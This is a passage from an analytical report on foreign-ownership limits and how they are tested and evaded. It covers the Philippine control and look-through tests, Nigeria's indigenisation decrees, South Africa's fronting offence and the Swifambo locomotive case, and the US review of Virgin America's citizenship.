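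He also showed that the look-through rule can let a foreign-controlled company pass. In 1990 the regulator considered a new company in which Filipinos would own 30% and the textile firm Indo Phil would own 70%. Indo Phil was 56% foreign-owned and 44% Filipino-owned. The look-through count gave a Filipino share of 30% + (70% × 44%) = 60.8%, which was enough. But foreigners could outvote the Filipinos in Indo Phil, and Indo Phil would be able to outvote everyone else in the new company.

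The look-through rule in effect measures who gets the dividends. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers mostly at the Bank of Italy, also distinguishes dividend rights from control, in order to detect foreign takeovers of strategic companies. It uses "integrated ownership" for a shareholder's claim on dividends through all the layers, and "company control" for the ability to take decisions through a majority of votes. In a chain of companies, the claim on dividends and the control can belong to different people.

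The Philippine court ended up using both tests. In January 2015, Velasco (2015) rejected the companies' request to reconsider *Narra Nickel Mining and Development Corp. vs. Redmont Consolidated Mines Corp* and explained how the tests fit together. A company that fails the control test is foreign, and the inquiry stops there. If a company passes but there is doubt about who really controls it and benefits from it, the look-through count also applies. Indo Phil's company would now fail at the first step and McArthur at the second. Leonen dissented again but welcomed this part, because he had argued that look-through should only supplement the control test.

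For signs of doubt, the court relied on a list that the Department of Justice drew up in 1984 to identify dummies. The signs are that the foreign investor:

- provides practically all the funds;
- provides practically all the technology;
- manages the company and prepares its feasibility studies, despite being a minority shareholder.

A company can therefore meet the ownership percentages and still face a closer look because of how it operates. This scrutiny makes evasion harder, but also makes the law less predictable for honest joint ventures in which the foreign partner has most of the money and expertise, as is often the case. Leonen opened his first dissent by complaining that unclear rules put investors off. The regulator favoured the control test from 1990, but its lawyers endorsed look-through in 2010, so a company could have obeyed the official policy when it was set up and broken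 it later without changing anything.

Look-through also has to stop somewhere. Leonen warned that tracing every share to a human being could go on forever, and that the owners of listed companies change daily. Velasco replied by citing a 1977 memorandum in which the regulator suggested tracing two levels for listed companies and three for others. Such a limit is practical, but a determined investor can use it to work out how many layers to add. In McArthur's case, the court treated Olympic as wholly Filipino without stating who owned it.

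### Sixty per cent of which shares?

Both counts can also mislead if some shares carry few or no votes, like the preference shares in Thailand. A company can reach 60% Filipino ownership by issuing non-voting shares to Filipinos, while foreigners still win every ordinary vote.

In *Gamboa v. Teves* (2011), the Supreme Court decided that "capital" in the constitution's rule on public utilities means only shares that can vote in the election of directors. The case concerned PLDT, a telephone company. Foreigners held 64.27% of its common shares in 2010, according to *De Facto Control* (Geronimo, 2017), so it was well over the 40% limit on foreign ownership. The court also required Filipinos to be the beneficial owners of 60% of the capital, as well as hold 60% of the votes.

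The court applied this to layered ownership the next year, when foreign creditors of Bayantel, another telecommunications company, wanted to convert the debt they were owed into shares. Velasco describes a plan in which they would have held 40% directly and more through a holding company that owned the remaining 60%. The plan was meant to satisfy the control test, but the court rejected it because it would have given the creditors more than 60% of the common shares. Congress has since relaxed the limits on foreign ownership in telecommunications.

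The regulations under the Foreign Investments Act deal with nominees more directly than either count does. They state that "mere legal title is not enough", and that shares do not count as Filipino if the holder has assigned the votes to a foreigner. At Quay Storage, Ms Sabo's proxy would have been enough to disqualify her 51 shares. The look-through formula would have counted them as Filipino, because it traces ownership through companies only until it reaches a person, and Sabo is a citizen. A foreigner behind a citizen can therefore go undetected unless someone discovers the side agreement.

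### What a 40% stake can decide

The control test is based on the assumption that a shareholder with most of the votes has control and a minority shareholder does not. Geronimo challenges this with the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power from game theory. The calculation starts with a list of every group of shareholders with enough votes to pass a resolution. A shareholder is critical to a group if the group could not pass the resolution without that shareholder's votes. Each shareholder's voting power is the number of groups to which they are critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all shareholders.

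Suppose one foreigner holds 40% of a company, the legal maximum, and two Filipinos hold 30% each. Ordinary resolutions need a simple majority, and major changes need two-thirds. No shareholder can pass either alone, which leaves four possible groups of two or more shareholders.

| Shareholders voting yes | Votes | Critical under simple majority | Critical under two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigner and first Filipino | 70% | Both | Both |
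| Foreigner and second Filipino | 70% | Both | Both |
| The two Filipinos | 60% | Both | Resolution fails |
| All three | 100% | Nobody | Foreigner only |

Under a simple majority, each shareholder is critical twice, so each has a third of the power and the foreigner's extra 10% makes no difference. Under a two-thirds rule, the Filipinos can pass nothing without the foreigner, who needs the vote of only one of them. The foreigner is therefore critical three times and each Filipino once, which gives the foreigner 60% of the power and each Filipino 20%.

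If a single Filipino held the whole 60%, the foreigner would have no power under a simple majority and half the power under a two-thirds rule. In this example, the same 40% stake can give the foreigner anywhere from none to 60% of the power, depending on how the other shares are divided and what shareholders are deciding. The control test treats all these cases alike because it adds the Filipino shares together, as if Filipinos always voted as a bloc.

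Geronimo applies the method to McArthur and disagrees with the Supreme Court. Under a simple majority rule, Olympic could outvote MBMI in Madridejos, so MBMI's 33.31% stake there gave it no power. Olympic could then direct all of Madridejos's votes in McArthur, which outnumbered MBMI's own 39.98%. He concludes that the Filipino side effectively controlled ordinary decisions. Under a two-thirds rule, MBMI's 39.98% was enough to veto decisions in McArthur, and he gives the two sides equal power.

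He also finds that MBMI had no power in Madridejos even under a two-thirds rule, but this seems to be a mistake. Two-thirds of 10,000 shares is 6,667, and Olympic held 6,663. To pass a major resolution against MBMI, Olympic needed at least four of the six people who held one share each. MBMI could block it by winning over three of the six, so if the American and the Canadian among them sided with MBMI, it needed only one of the four Filipinos. Counting every group with the correct threshold gives Olympic about 46% of the voting power, MBMI 22% and each single-share holder 5%.

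The index gives someone with one share in 10,000 a twentieth of the power, which is odd, but those single shares could matter in a close vote. The court called their holders "nominal" shareholders and noticed that the same names kept appearing in the companies around MBMI. Two of the four Filipinos with one share in Madridejos also had one in McArthur. The index treats every possible alliance as equally likely, so it can't show whether these shareholders would have voted with Olympic or with MBMI.

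Geronimo makes a stronger objection to multiplying percentages to determine who has control. Suppose A owns 70% of D, and D owns half of E. Under the look-through rule, A owns 35% of E. But A decides how D votes, and D can block any resolution in E, so A has a veto there. Whoever holds a majority in one company controls all of that company's votes in the next, regardless of the other shareholders' percentages.

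His figures for PLDT show how a small stake can gain power when ownership is scattered. In March 2016 the Japanese group NTT held 20.35% of the common shares, First Pacific 25.57% and J.G. Summit 8.01%, while the public held nearly all the rest. He leaves out the public, reasoning that thousands of small investors will not vote as a bloc. The three large holders then have a third of the power each under a simple majority rule, while NTT and First Pacific have half each under a two-thirds rule. This probably overstates NTT's power, since small investors do sometimes vote, and even some of them could change the result. His comparison of foreign and Filipino power also depends on treating First Pacific as Filipino.

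### Finance and contracts outside the formulas

NTT also had rights in PLDT that would have been just as strong if such calculations had put its voting power at zero. Geronimo quotes PLDT's disclosure that an agreement gave two NTT companies, acting together, "contractual veto rights" over capital spending above $50 million, issues of common stock, new lines of business and mergers. An official could not find these rights by counting shares, but would find them by reading the company's filings.

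A shareholders' agreement may also undermine his conclusion about the mining companies. MBMI said in its accounts that the agreement gave it "joint control" of Tesoro and of Sara Marie, Tesoro's majority shareholder. On the share register, Olympic could outvote MBMI in Sara Marie by two to one. If the agreement was as MBMI described it, Olympic had presumably given up the right to use that majority on its own, and the finding that Filipinos controlled Tesoro's ordinary decisions would be wrong.

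MBMI's payments gave the Supreme Court its reason to look through the layers, but the court left the payments out of its calculation of foreign ownership, which counted Olympic's unpaid shares as fully Filipino. MBMI lost because it held too many shares. If it had held 30% of McArthur directly and 14% of Madridejos, and Madridejos had owned the other 70% of McArthur, the formula would have given a foreign share of 30% + (70% × 14%) = 39.8%. McArthur would have passed both counts even if MBMI had paid for every share. A court could still have asked who the beneficial owners were, but it would have needed evidence of their agreements, because the calculated foreign share would have been within the limit.

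Dependence is even harder to measure. On paper, Olympic could have outvoted MBMI on when to open a mine or whom to hire. But an exploration company spends money for years before it earns any, and nearly all the paid-in money was MBMI's. If MBMI could have stopped paying, Olympic would have had good reason to agree with it on anything important. The two would then have voted the same way, so a record of Olympic never losing a vote would not show that it was in charge, as with Aghion and Tirole's subordinates.

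The 1984 list of signs comes closest to detecting foreign control that doesn't depend on shareholding, since it covers who supplies the money and technology and who runs the business. American regulators have gone further and made financing and conduct part of the test of control itself. In the Philippines, a court may count the shares again because of these facts, but a foreign investor with few enough shares may pass the second count too.

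## Local-ownership quotas in Nigeria and South Africa

The Philippine rule that citizens must own at least 60% of a mining company is equivalent to a 40% cap on foreign ownership. Nigeria's laws in the 1970s and South Africa's since 2003 were instead meant to give shares and jobs to Nigerians and Black South Africans, respectively, in economies that other people largely owned. In Nigeria, a foreign company could sell a majority of its shares to genuine investors and still run the business, so it did not need nominees.

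### Nigeria's decrees of 1972 and 1977

Non-Nigerians held about 60% of the shares in Nigerian industry in the 1960s, according to The Republic's *Nigeria's Unfinished Quest for Economic Independence*. The country had already partly filled its civil service and army with Nigerians in the 1950s, before independence. Company ownership was a different problem because officials normally do the work of their posts, but a shareholder may have no part in running the company.

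Nigeria's government committed itself to "indigenisation" in its 1970 development plan and carried it out through the Nigerian Enterprises Promotion Decrees of 1972 and 1977. The first took effect in April 1974. According to Wikipedia's article *Nigerian Enterprises Promotion Decree*, civil servants championed the policy, as did Nigerian businessmen, who had wanted protection from foreign competitors since colonial times.

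The Nigerian Enterprises Promotion Decrees of 1972 and 1977 closed some sectors to foreign companies and let them stay in others if Nigerians held at least 40% of the shares (Van de Walle, 2012, *Decision Making in Postcolonial Africa*). The 1977 decree sorted businesses into three schedules, which required Nigerians to own 100%, 60% or 40% of a company. Foreigners who already owned companies therefore had to find Nigerian buyers. *The Nigerian Enterprises Promotion Decrees (1972 and 1977) and indigenisation in Nigeria*, a thesis based partly on interviews from 1982 to 1985, treats the oil boom of the period as essential to the decrees' timing. Oil money probably also made buyers easier to find.

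### Six thousand owners and one manager

Suppose a British company owns all 10 million shares of a soap factory in Lagos, and the law requires Nigerians to hold 60%. The company sells 6 million shares to 6,000 teachers, traders and civil servants, who buy 1,000 each with their own money. If the factory earns 10 million naira and pays it all out, each receives 1,000 naira. None of them has signed a proxy or taken a loan from the seller, and all can vote or sell their shares as they like.

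The British company still has 40% of the votes in one block. If a third of the small investors vote and all of them oppose the company, it wins by 40% to 20%. More than 4,000 of the 6,000 would have to vote against it to defeat it.

They also have little reason to try. Say the factory pays its former owner 2 million naira a year under a technical service agreement for recipes, machinery and training that are worth only 1 million. Ending the overcharge would raise the small investors' dividends by 600,000 naira a year in total, but by only 100 naira each. If an accountant charged 5,000 naira to prove the overcharge, an investor who hired one alone would need 50 years to recover the fee. Aghion and Tirole make this point about owners who split the returns. A single Nigerian who held all 60% would hire the accountant. Nigerians would own the same percentage either way, so a foreign owner who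 wants to stay in charge does better to sell to thousands of people than to one.

The British company has other ways to keep control after a genuine sale. The technical agreement might let it withdraw its brand and recipes if the board changes, so shareholders who won a vote to replace directors could be left with a factory but no product to make. Before selling, the company could change the voting rules to require two-thirds of the votes to appoint a director, so that a 40% holder can block any appointment. It could also split the business in two, sell 60% of the part that distributes soap, and keep a majority of the part that makes the ingredients, if that part falls under a lower local-ownership quota.

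It could instead sell to one rich Nigerian who wants dividends but doesn't want to run a soap factory. To an outsider, this silent partner looks like Ms Sabo at Quay Storage, because neither interferes. But he paid for his shares, keeps the income and could replace the managers next month if he changed his mind.

### How much control the managers kept

*Multinationals, the State and Control of the Nigerian Economy* (Biersteker, 1987) reports that managers of multinational companies were confident they still controlled their joint ventures, even where they had lost the majority of the shares. The managers described combining strategies to suit the industry, the country and their own organisation. Management textbooks of the time listed some of the options: refusing new investments, cultivating local allies, selling ownership selectively, and even changing the company's nationality.

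Biersteker presents this as the managers' own view, one of six perspectives he compares, and he gives a good reason to discount it. Managers rarely admit to losing control of a company, because the admission would reflect badly on them. A manager who now has to consult a Nigerian chairman before every large purchase may still tell head office that nothing has changed. Still, the claim is plausible wherever the foreign partner supplies technology that local shareholders cannot get elsewhere, and the soap example suggests that outvoting a scattered majority takes no great skill.

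The same managers tended to judge the local business elite by how far it shared their values and working methods. If they promoted Nigerians on that basis, a Nigerian managing director might have had full authority over the factory and used it much as a British one would have. In Aghion and Tirole's model, such a director is an agent whose interests closely match the principal's. The promotion gives a Nigerian a salary and experience, and the director may later use that experience to set up a rival firm. In the meantime, the promotion does little to change the company's decisions.

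Selling to 6,000 small investors spreads the profits more widely than selling to one rich partner, but leaves Nigerians with less say over what the factory makes. According to The Republic, indigenisation also aims to acquire foreign technology, adapt it and eventually produce technology locally. Buying shares does not achieve this by itself, particularly if the seller keeps supplying the know-how under contract.

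The sales also favoured Nigerians who had savings or could borrow, because others could not afford the shares. Left-wing critics went further and argued that the Nigerian business class had never intended to take control of the economy from foreigners. That would explain why so few of the new owners seem to have pressed for control, but so would the small size of their shareholdings, which would limit owners of any class or intention.

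Foreign managers made nearly the opposite complaint. According to Biersteker, they believed that a country that really took control of foreign companies would end up worse off, because productivity would fall and new investment would stop. Uche, writing about British companies and the decrees, finds that businesses increasingly lost interest in long-term investment in Nigeria. This is some evidence for the managers' view, but a company that keeps full control can also lose interest because it has to share profits.

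The government began to loosen the ownership limits in December 1989. The *Nigerian Enterprises Promotion Act* (1989) replaced the earlier schedules with a single list of businesses reserved for Nigerians and dissolved the board that the 1977 decree had set up. Foreigners could own even a listed business if it had at least 20 million naira of capital. The law still protected small Nigerian firms from small foreign ones, but it let foreigners wholly own large companies, although foreign control of these had been the main worry. A new investment law repealed the remaining restrictions in 1995.

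### South Africa's scorecard and the offence of fronting

South Africa's Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment Act of 2003 responded to the exclusion of Black people from most of the economy under apartheid. It relies more on a scorecard than on fixed quotas. A company earns points for Black ownership, Black managers and other contributions such as training, and its total determines a status level that counts when it bids for state contracts.

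A company can earn ownership points by having Black shareholders or by selling a division to a Black-owned company. A multinational that does not want local shareholders can instead pay into an approved empowerment programme, which counts as an "equity equivalent".

The conditions for selling a division are meant to prevent sales that transfer ownership only on paper. The buyers must keep the assets for at least three years, and the seller may not have an agreement to buy them back. The division must be free to choose its customers and suppliers, and any work it does for the seller must be on fair terms. Northgate's option over Ms Sabo's shares would have broken the rule against buy-back agreements.

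Fronting means presenting a member of a favoured group as an owner or manager when that person has little power or benefit. South African prosecutors previously had to treat it as fraud, which meant proving a deliberate misrepresentation that caused or could cause harm. The trade minister blamed this requirement for the low number of convictions. An amendment passed in 2013 made fronting a separate offence from October 2014.

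The amended Act defines a fronting practice as any arrangement that directly or indirectly undermines the Act's objectives. Werksmans' *Recent high court case clarifies fronting practices*, a law firm's note, sets out the four examples that follow in the statute:

- a company appoints Black people but discourages or prevents them from taking a substantial part in its core activities;
- the economic benefits of a company's empowerment status do not reach Black people in the proportions that the legal documents specify;
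- a company uses a legal relationship with a Black person to gain status without giving that person the benefits one would expect from the position;
- a company makes an agreement with another to gain status, and the terms are unfair, restrict whom it can deal with, or leave it without the resources to keep operating.

In South Africa, a company can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover for fronting, and an individual can go to prison for up to ten years. Offenders can also be barred from doing business with the state for ten years. A person can be convicted if they ought reasonably to have known about the fronting. Thai prosecutors, by comparison, have to show why a shareholder bought the shares.

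The first example is unusual among the legal provisions in this report because it concerns what people do at work. A company that appoints a Black finance director and never shows her the accounts could be guilty even if she owns her shares outright and draws a full salary. The Act would have been harder to apply to the Lagos soap factory, because its 6,000 investors hold no posts from which anyone could exclude them and receive exactly the dividends due on their shares. A prosecutor would probably have to rely on the general wording about undermining the Act's objectives.

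Lawyers dislike those general words most. BusinessLIVE (2017) called the definition "broad, vague and ambiguous", and Werksmans warned that it could catch honest empowerment deals. Such deals often have unequal terms for innocent reasons, such as a new Black-owned supplier having only one large customer. A narrower definition would be fairer to these companies, but others could use it to work out what to leave out of their written agreements.

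### Swifambo's locomotives

The leading case concerns the Passenger Rail Agency of South Africa (PRASA), a state company. In 2011 the Spanish arm of Vossloh, a German rail manufacturer, advised PRASA, at PRASA's request, on what PRASA's fleet needed, and recommended buying 100 locomotives. PRASA then invited bids. According to GroundUp's *Appeal Court strikes down infamous locomotive contract*, a man without engineering qualifications wrote the specifications, which matched Vossloh's locomotives.

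Vossloh did not bid. The winner was Swifambo Rail Leasing, a newly formed Black-owned company with no experience of railways. In March 2013 it signed a contract to supply 70 locomotives for R3.5 billion, or roughly $380 million at the time. A separate agreement between Swifambo and Vossloh settled who would do what:

| | Vossloh | Swifambo |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Designed, built and supplied the locomotives | Accepted delivery and passed them to PRASA |
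| Decisions | Controlled operations, including who sat on Swifambo's steering committee | Minor administration |
| Knowledge | Kept its technology and suppliers to itself | Had to destroy Vossloh's confidential information afterwards |
| Duty to PRASA | None by contract | Liable for all 70 locomotives |

Swifambo had taken on every obligation to PRASA but had no factory, no technical staff and hardly any money of its own. Pather and Nkomo report in *The European company that profited from corruption at PRASA* that a forensic auditor's draft report found Vossloh had even paid Swifambo's start-up costs. If the locomotives were late or useless, PRASA could sue only Swifambo, which had little to pay it with. Using Swifambo as a front gave Vossloh an empowerment rating and also shielded it from being sued by PRASA, which may have been worth as much.

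Only 13 locomotives arrived before the contract collapsed, and they were too tall for the network. *The unlucky purchase*, an account by another law firm, Cox Yeats, says they were taller than even Vossloh's specifications allowed.

After a new board took over at PRASA, it asked the High Court to cancel its own contract. The court did so in July 2017 and found that Swifambo was a "token participant" that Vossloh had paid for the use of its rating. Swifambo argued that nobody had exploited it, and it had in fact made a great deal of money. The judge answered that the Act was meant to benefit Black South Africans in general, who had gained no skills, jobs or assets from the deal. He also held that fronting does not require anyone to be deceived, so it made no difference that some PRASA officials knew about the arrangement. Vossloh could lawfully have earned ownership points through the equity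 equivalent programme.

*Interpretation of "Fronting Practice"* (2019), a law journal note, supports the result but argues that the judge misread part of the definition. He relied on the words about restricting a company's suppliers and customers. Those words come almost unchanged from the rules on selling a division to Black owners, and Vossloh had not sold Swifambo a division. The note seems right about the source of the words, but this makes little difference here, because an arrangement in which one company does all the work and the other is paid for its rating would frustrate the Act's objectives on any reading.

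The Supreme Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the decision in November 2018. Judge Carole Lewis wrote that "Swifambo's real role was undoubtedly to enable Vossloh to become the real bidder". She pointed out that no skills or assets were transferred, and that there was an agreement under which Swifambo added nothing of value. The Constitutional Court refused to hear a further appeal.

PRASA lost its locomotives and Swifambo its contract more because of corrupt PRASA officials than because of fronting. The opening of the appeal judgment, which Polity reproduces, lists the officials' dishonest and corrupt conduct first, and Swifambo did not dispute that the award was corrupt. The scorecard gave Vossloh a reason to use a front, but such an obvious front needed the officials' help to succeed, because an honest tender committee would have noticed that a bidder with no history in rail could not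 build a locomotive.

### What PRASA got back

PRASA had paid Swifambo about R2.65 billion, much of it in advance. The 13 locomotives delivered did not fit, and at the contract price of R50 million each they would have cost R650 million, about a quarter of what PRASA had paid. The Citizen reported in *SIU tells Parliament that Prasa plans to use Swifambo's 'too tall' trains* that, according to state investigators, Swifambo passed R1.8 billion to Vossloh and R776 million to 28 other recipients, apparently including R246 million in tax.

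Swifambo went into liquidation in 2018. The Mail & Guardian explained that PRASA had no contract with Vossloh under which it could pursue the money itself, so recovery was up to the liquidators. TimesLIVE (2021) reported that an investigator expected liquidation to return only R65 million. By 2024 the liquidators had auctioned eight locomotives for just under R100 million, about a quarter of what PRASA had agreed to pay for them. Pather and Nkomo report that Vossloh had not repaid anything.

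PRASA also discussed taking 23 locomotives as its share of the liquidation, six already in South Africa and 17 still in Spain. It had gone to court to reject them, but it was short of locomotives and apparently meant to use them.

The liquidators lost another possible source of money in May 2026, when the High Court refused to order the tax authority to return about R235 million of value-added tax. They had argued that Swifambo was a shelf company that never carried on a genuine business. In *Ndyamara N.O. and Others v CSARS* (Lenyai, 2026), the court held that for tax purposes it had, because it issued invoices and received payments for over two years. It did not matter that a subcontractor did the work. Swifambo's contribution was too slight to count under the empowerment law, but it still had a real enterprise under the tax law because, as with Alibaba's licence holders, different laws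 apply different tests to the same company.

No one has been prosecuted over the contract itself. Police investigators told Parliament in August 2026 that they were still investigating and had yet to appoint the forensic accountants they needed, according to the activist Zackie Achmat in GroundUp's *11 years, R6-billion later* (2026). The only conviction officials could point to was of the man behind the specifications, for lying about his qualifications. In October, Achmat's group delivered bank records to prosecutors and gave them 30 days to say what they had done, GroundUp's *#UniteBehind Demands Prosecutions Over R3.5-Billion 'Too-Tall Trains'* (2026) reports.

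The 2013 amendment may not help prosecutors much, because the new offence took effect 19 months after PRASA and Swifambo signed their contract. Prosecutors would probably have to charge the original deal as fraud or corruption, with the heavier burden of proof that the amendment was meant to remove. The civil courts had an easier task because they only had to decide whether a public contract should stand.

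### The case for the scorecard

Swifambo is a poor guide to how empowerment deals usually turn out, because a company that sold a quarter of its shares to Black investors on fair terms would have no reason to end up in court. The B-BBEE Commission, which oversees the policy and investigates fronting, launched a report on national trends in 2026 under the theme "B-BBEE Is Working", according to Bizcommunity's *Commission to launch report on BEE trends*. The commission is not a neutral judge of whether the policy works, but its defenders can fairly say that a few notorious cases of fronting don't settle the question.

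Defenders of South Africa's scorecard can also say that it measures more than share ownership. A company met Nigeria's quotas once enough Nigerians appeared on the share register, and a foreign owner could then arrange for them to have no influence. A South African company that wants a high rating must also promote and train people. This is harder to fake over many years, since a trained engineer keeps her training even if the company hired her only for the points. However, these benefits take a long time to appear, while a company can use a front to get a rating within weeks.

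Change has been slow in South Africa's legal profession. *SA legal sector set for a major shake-up* (Sokutu, 2026) reports that white partners still dominate the top law firms after three decades of democracy. The government has responded with a separate set of empowerment codes for lawyers. Law firms cannot easily use passive shareholders, because partners normally do the work and bring in the clients themselves. To raise its Black ownership, a firm must either find Black lawyers whom clients will pay for, or train them and hand over some of its clients, which the existing partners may be reluctant to do.

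## United States tests of actual control: Virgin America and TikTok

In the United States, a regulator examines who controls an airline before the airline may sell tickets, whereas Swifambo had signed its contract four years before a South African court examined who did the company's work.

### Three tests for an American airline

Only a "citizen of the United States" may run an airline between American cities. For a company to qualify, the U.S. Code sets three main requirements. Citizens must own or control at least 75% of the votes, the president and at least two-thirds of the directors and other managing officers must be citizens, and citizens must have actual control of the company. Travel Weekly's *DOT ruling says Virgin America is a faux American* adds that foreigners may own at most 49% of the whole company.

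The statute once contained only the quotas. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Actual Control of U.S. Air Carriers* (2006) traces the third test to a 1971 decision by the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines until the end of 1984. The decision was about an air freight business. Congress added the phrase "actual control" to the statute in 2003 but did not define it. Without the actual control test, an investor could meet both quotas and still run the airline, for example by lending it most of its money or choosing the citizens who serve as its directors and officers. The department therefore considers an airline's finances, managers and contracts together, and no single fact decides the outcome.

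The purpose of the test is less clear. In 2005 the department proposed letting foreign investors take part in commercial decisions, as long as citizens kept control of safety, security, military airlift and the company's founding documents. Only investors whose home countries opened their airline markets to Americans would have qualified. This suggests the department cared about national security and bargaining power in trade talks, neither of which requires a citizen to set ticket prices. Unions and several airlines opposed the change, and the department withdrew it. In *Crippling United States Airlines*, Gjerset calls the official interpretations of the limits "archaic".

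An airline can depend heavily on a foreign business and still pass the actual control test. ASTAR, a cargo airline, flew for the DHL delivery network under contracts that obliged DHL to use its flights. Opponents argued that DHL controlled it, but the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2004-5-10* (2004) left in place a judge's finding that ASTAR was American.

### How Virgin America failed in 2006

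Virgin Group, Richard Branson's British business, set up an American airline in January 2004 under the name Best Air. Virgin wrote the business plan, hired the executives, ordered the aircraft and then looked for American investors. In November 2005 VAI Partners, an investment company funded mainly by hedge funds, took 75% of the voting rights. The airline, by then called Virgin America, applied for its licence 17 days later.

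Virgin Group and two of its executives held the other 25%. One executive, Frances Farrow, had only 100 shares, but these carried 13.6% of all votes at the time.

American, Continental, Delta, US Airways and the pilots' union opposed the application. Like Redmont in the Philippines, the airlines had a commercial reason to look for weaknesses in it. The department let their lawyers read the confidential contracts, which a competitor would not normally see.

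The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (December 2006) proposed to refuse the licence. VAI failed the ownership quota because its money came largely through Cayman Islands funds and partnerships with foreign members. The department treated each company in the chain as either American or foreign, rather than multiplying the percentages as the Philippine look-through rule does, because it reserved that method for cases with small, passive foreign investors.

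Virgin America easily met the office quota. It had no president, so the department looked at the chief executive, Fred Reid, who was an American citizen. The airline's opponents wanted to count him as foreign because Branson had appointed him. The department replied that only his citizenship mattered for the office quota, but that his ties to Branson still mattered for actual control. Under an office quota alone, a foreign investor could therefore have chosen the whole management, as long as enough of the people it chose were Americans.

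On actual control, the department relied on five kinds of evidence.

The first was the managers' history. Reid had worked for the project for more than a year before the American investors arrived, and other managers had started out at Virgin Group or at the airline while Virgin controlled it. The second was that the airline had kept important contracts Virgin had negotiated, including aircraft leases from June 2004, apparently without any real change.

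The third issue was money. By January 2007 Virgin Group had supplied $233.3 million of the airline's $243.3 million in funding, or 96%, nearly all of it as loans. The American hedge funds had put in $10 million and held put options, which are rights to sell shares back on agreed terms. If the airline had no licence within 18 months of applying, the funds could sell their shares to Virgin and recover their money with 8% interest. A second option let them sell after launch if the airline missed certain targets. The department thought this suggested that the funds' role was "creating an impression of U.S. citizenship". Unlike Ms Sabo at Quay Storage, the funds had invested their own money, but until the airline had its licence they risked little more than she did.

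The fourth was the licence to use the Virgin name, which American Airlines said ran for 30 years. The licence limited where the airline could fly and which partners could sell seats on its flights. It also banned flights above 85,000 feet, though Virgin America pointed out that no civilian jet could fly that high. The department later accepted this term because Virgin Group was planning commercial flights to the edge of space. The department allowed an airline to use a foreign brand under licence, provided the airline could make its own decisions and survive without it.

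Finally, Virgin Group could veto matters such as large contracts, capital spending and new subsidiaries. A dividend needed approval from holders of 80% of the votes, so VAI could not declare one alone, even though it held 75% to Virgin's 25%. The department called this kind of blocking power "negative control".

### What the airline changed

Virgin America disputed the findings but offered to change almost everything the department had criticised. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2007), issued in March, accepted most of the offer and added conditions. The department's *Final Order* (2007) followed in May.

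| Virgin Group's link | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 25% of the votes | Same stake, voted by an American trustee |
| Board | Three of nine voting directors | Two directors, and no right to seats on the pay committee |
| Chief executive | Branson's appointee | A successor with no earlier ties to Virgin, within six months |
| Loans | Vetoes over dividends, senior debt and changes to the business | Those vetoes removed |
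| Brand | Limits on routes and partners | Freedom to fly under another name without paying royalties |

The airline also had to keep the hedge funds' foreign investors out of VAI entirely, so that they could not share in its profits.

A voting trust separates the votes on a shareholding from the right to its profits. Virgin Group could nominate the trustee, but the American directors had to approve the choice and any dismissal by Virgin. If those directors saw a conflict of interest, the trustee had to cast Virgin's votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes.

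Suppose the American shares were later spread among many people, who voted on whether to end the brand licence. Holders of 45% of all votes want to end it and holders of 30% want to keep it. If Virgin voted its own 25%, the licence would survive by 55% to 45%. Under the trust, 15 of Virgin's 25 points count towards ending the licence and 10 towards keeping it, so it ends by 60% to 40%, and Virgin keeps its shares without affecting the result.

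The airline accepted every condition except Reid's removal. It asked the department to drop that condition or, failing that, to let him stay for at least a year. The department gave him six months, plus up to three as a consultant. It did not accuse him of taking orders from Branson, but it seems to have thought that his history with Virgin made Branson's influence likely enough to justify removing him, and that no contract term could eliminate that influence.

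The department allowed Virgin Group's loans to remain because it decided that their size alone did not amount to control once the vetoes were gone. This is the weakest part of the decision, because a lender without a veto can still refuse the next loan. However, the financing plan would raise VAI's total investment to $118.9 million, against $88.4 million from Virgin, increasing the Americans' share of the money from 4% to 57%.

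Some of the new American investment was less committed than it looked. American Airlines calculated that Virgin America could buy back $10 million of special shares after six months for about $15 million. Only directors with no interest in those shares could approve the purchase, which in practice meant Virgin's two directors. The department agreed with this reading and required Virgin America to report any such purchase. It also left the put options in place because they reduced the investors' risk but did not remove it.

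The airline's opponents doubted that the freedom to drop the Virgin name was worth much. Delta said that dropping the name would mean creating a new and separate airline. US Airways argued that the test should be how much control Virgin had while the airline used its name, since importing that name was the whole point of the business. Both objections seem strong. The change let the airline drop the name, which probably improved its bargaining position, but few managers would have wanted to do so.

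### Who steered the airline afterwards

US Airways had also warned that the hedge funds would not stay, and by the department's next major review Virgin America was replacing their investment. *DOT Says Virgin America is a US Citizen*, a post on the aviation blog Cranky Flier, reported that Cyrus, one of the original funds, had agreed to invest again. Four directors and one incoming director supplied the rest of the new equity, and Virgin Group lent another $63.4 million.

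The Department of Transportation approved Virgin America's status as a U.S. citizen on 8 January 2010, according to CAPA's *Virgin America remains a U.S. citizen, DOT finds* (2010). Business Travel News' *DOT affirmed Virgin America's eligibility to operate domestic U.S. service* reports that the airline had promised to find new capital outside Virgin Group. So three years after the restructuring, it still depended on Virgin's money, even though it had a new chief executive, David Cush.

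In 2016, Virgin America agreed to sell itself to Alaska Air Group for $2.6 billion. Branson wrote that the sale saddened him but that he could not stop it, because the department had made him take some of his shares as non-voting stock. This is the best evidence that control had moved, since he could presumably have kept the airline independent if he had still controlled it.

Virgin lost the power to decide what happened to the airline, but its brand licence still entitled it to royalties from the new owner, Alaska. In 2007 the department had insisted that the airline pay no royalties on flights without the Virgin name. In 2023 the High Court in London held that, under a later version of the licence, Alaska still owed Virgin a minimum royalty of about $8 million a year even though it had stopped using the name.

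### Defence contractors with foreign parents

American defence rules separate votes from profits more fully than the Virgin trust did. A foreign group may own all of an American company that works on classified projects if it gives up control under an agreement with the government. In a proxy agreement, the parent keeps the shares and transfers the votes to proxy holders. In a voting trust, it transfers legal title to the shares as well. The people who receive the votes must be American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its parent, and the government must approve them.

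They sit on the board and run the company without instructions from the parent, which still receives the profits. They need the parent's consent only for a few major steps, such as selling the business, merging it or filing for bankruptcy. At Quay Storage, Ms Sabo gave Northgate both an irrevocable proxy and most of the income, whereas here the foreign owner gives the proxy to local citizens but keeps the income.

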